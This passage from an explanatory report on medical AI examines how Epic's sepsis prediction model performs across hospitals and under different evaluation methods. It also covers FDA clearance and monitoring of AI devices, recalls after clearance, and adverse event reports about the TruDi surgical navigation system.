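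| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

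The old version's AUROC on these visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. Its performance also dropped little when the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first order, so it seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicion.

This result is not directly comparable with 0.47, because Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while the newer study included many short emergency visits. Doctors could also see the new model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably, so this effect was probably small.

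Each hospital has to test the model itself because the threshold that catches 60% of cases differs between hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60%. The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't make reliable predictions for them. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% means catching only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

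A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of the new version, without local retraining, at three hospitals near Boston. When the researchers used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

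The per-patient method doesn't count early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis later. It also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what doctors experience, but its results depend on the time window chosen. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions, over a 12-hour window, and got AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, so giving higher scores early in a stay, when sepsis is most common, could not raise the model's AUROC.

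Over the 12-hour window, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert. In the Boston data, an eight-hour silence lowered the AUROC to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. A hospital that adopts silencing should count the correct alerts it loses.

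A fault in the label may affect both versions and many competing products. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, a standard definition that many models, including Epic's second version, are trained to predict. A model could therefore predict the label three hours ahead and still be four hours later than the clinicians. A better algorithm trained on the same label would not correct this delay, though eight cases are too few to establish its size for sepsis in general.

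As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the original. The poor results from Michigan remain relevant to those still using the original. Neither study of the new version measured whether it saves lives.

### Clearance and later changes in the United States

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, note that this route does not require prospective testing on people.

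Comparing a new device with a predicate makes sense for a product such as a surgical clamp, because similar designs tend to fail in similar ways. The comparison is weaker for machine learning, because models with equal test scores can behave differently on new data. A new device could match its predicate on the usual tests but fail on patients for whom the predicate works.

Clearance also applies to a device as the manufacturer submitted it, but developers may want to retrain the model every year. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a fracture detector might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity stays above 93% on each scanner and in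 each age group.

Research on failure can help in choosing which tests to put in the plan. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to the model, not a hospital's changes to its scanner or to how it treats patients.

The FDA has tried to address such changes by regulating the whole life of a device. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that the agency first proposed a separate regulatory pathway for adaptive algorithms and later moved towards this lifecycle approach. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Scott, Prebula and Kontos's *AI as health care* summarises its main expectations: developers should explain the model's design, test it on representative groups of patients, address bias early, and monitor performance after sale for problems such as drift.

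On 30 September 2025, the agency then asked for public comment on how to do that monitoring (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked hospitals and companies which measures they use, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance gets worse. The request is not guidance and imposes no requirements. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

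Scott and colleagues write that the FDA's priorities for 2026 included final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general and new frameworks for evaluating performance in use. The agency has also relaxed its oversight of some decision-support tools if clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. That exemption relies on clinicians to catch errors, but the evidence on automation bias suggests clinicians often miss them.

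### Recalls after clearance

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. (A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, as well as a removal from the market.)

The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The researchers counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event, so a few devices with many recalls can dominate the total. Recently cleared devices have also not had time for a late recall, which inflates the share of early ones. Estimates that account for this still show the highest risk in the first year, with an estimated 3.4% of devices having a recall in that year and 8.2% within five years.

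Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, which could mean validation catches faults before sale. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined a slightly earlier list of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

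| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on clinical studies | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The raw difference in recall rates between devices with and without a clinical study is large, but it shrinks after adjusting for other features of the device. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware and has no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study (credible interval about 1% to 13%) and 4.9% without one (about 2% to 17%). These data are compatible with no difference. Including hardware was more strongly linked to recall than lacking a clinical study, and some of those recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

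A device's clinical study may not be informative. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, but only one of the 13 studies gave results by sex and two by age.

### Adverse event reports and the TruDi system

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE. Reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for health professionals. In the European Union, manufacturers must issue field safety notices when they correct a problem, and national regulators publish them. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the notices from 18 European countries and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different product name, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

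A large number of reports is also hard to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters reported on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi, one of them of an injury, in the roughly three years it was sold without AI. After its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, most of which alleged that the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

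Two patients who had strokes after operations are suing and claim the AI contributed. Reuters could not verify their claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the TruDi system in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries.

Reports rose about ninefold, from about 2.7 a year to about 25. But nobody has to report how many operations went well, so the risk per operation is unknown. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and were three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the system was as safe as before. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt reports. Nor does an individual report establish that the navigation system was at fault, because a surgeon can injure an artery even when the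 system works correctly, and the FDA does not design these reports to determine causes.

None of this shows that the AI was harmless. A ninefold increase is a good reason to investigate. Investigators could start by finding the number of operations before and after the change, then compare the rate of injuries per operation with the old and new software, for similar patients and surgeons. For a single injury, they would need the instrument position the system recorded at that moment and independent evidence of where the instrument was. If the recorded position was wrong, they could run the same scan through the old software to see whether the machine learning had caused the error.
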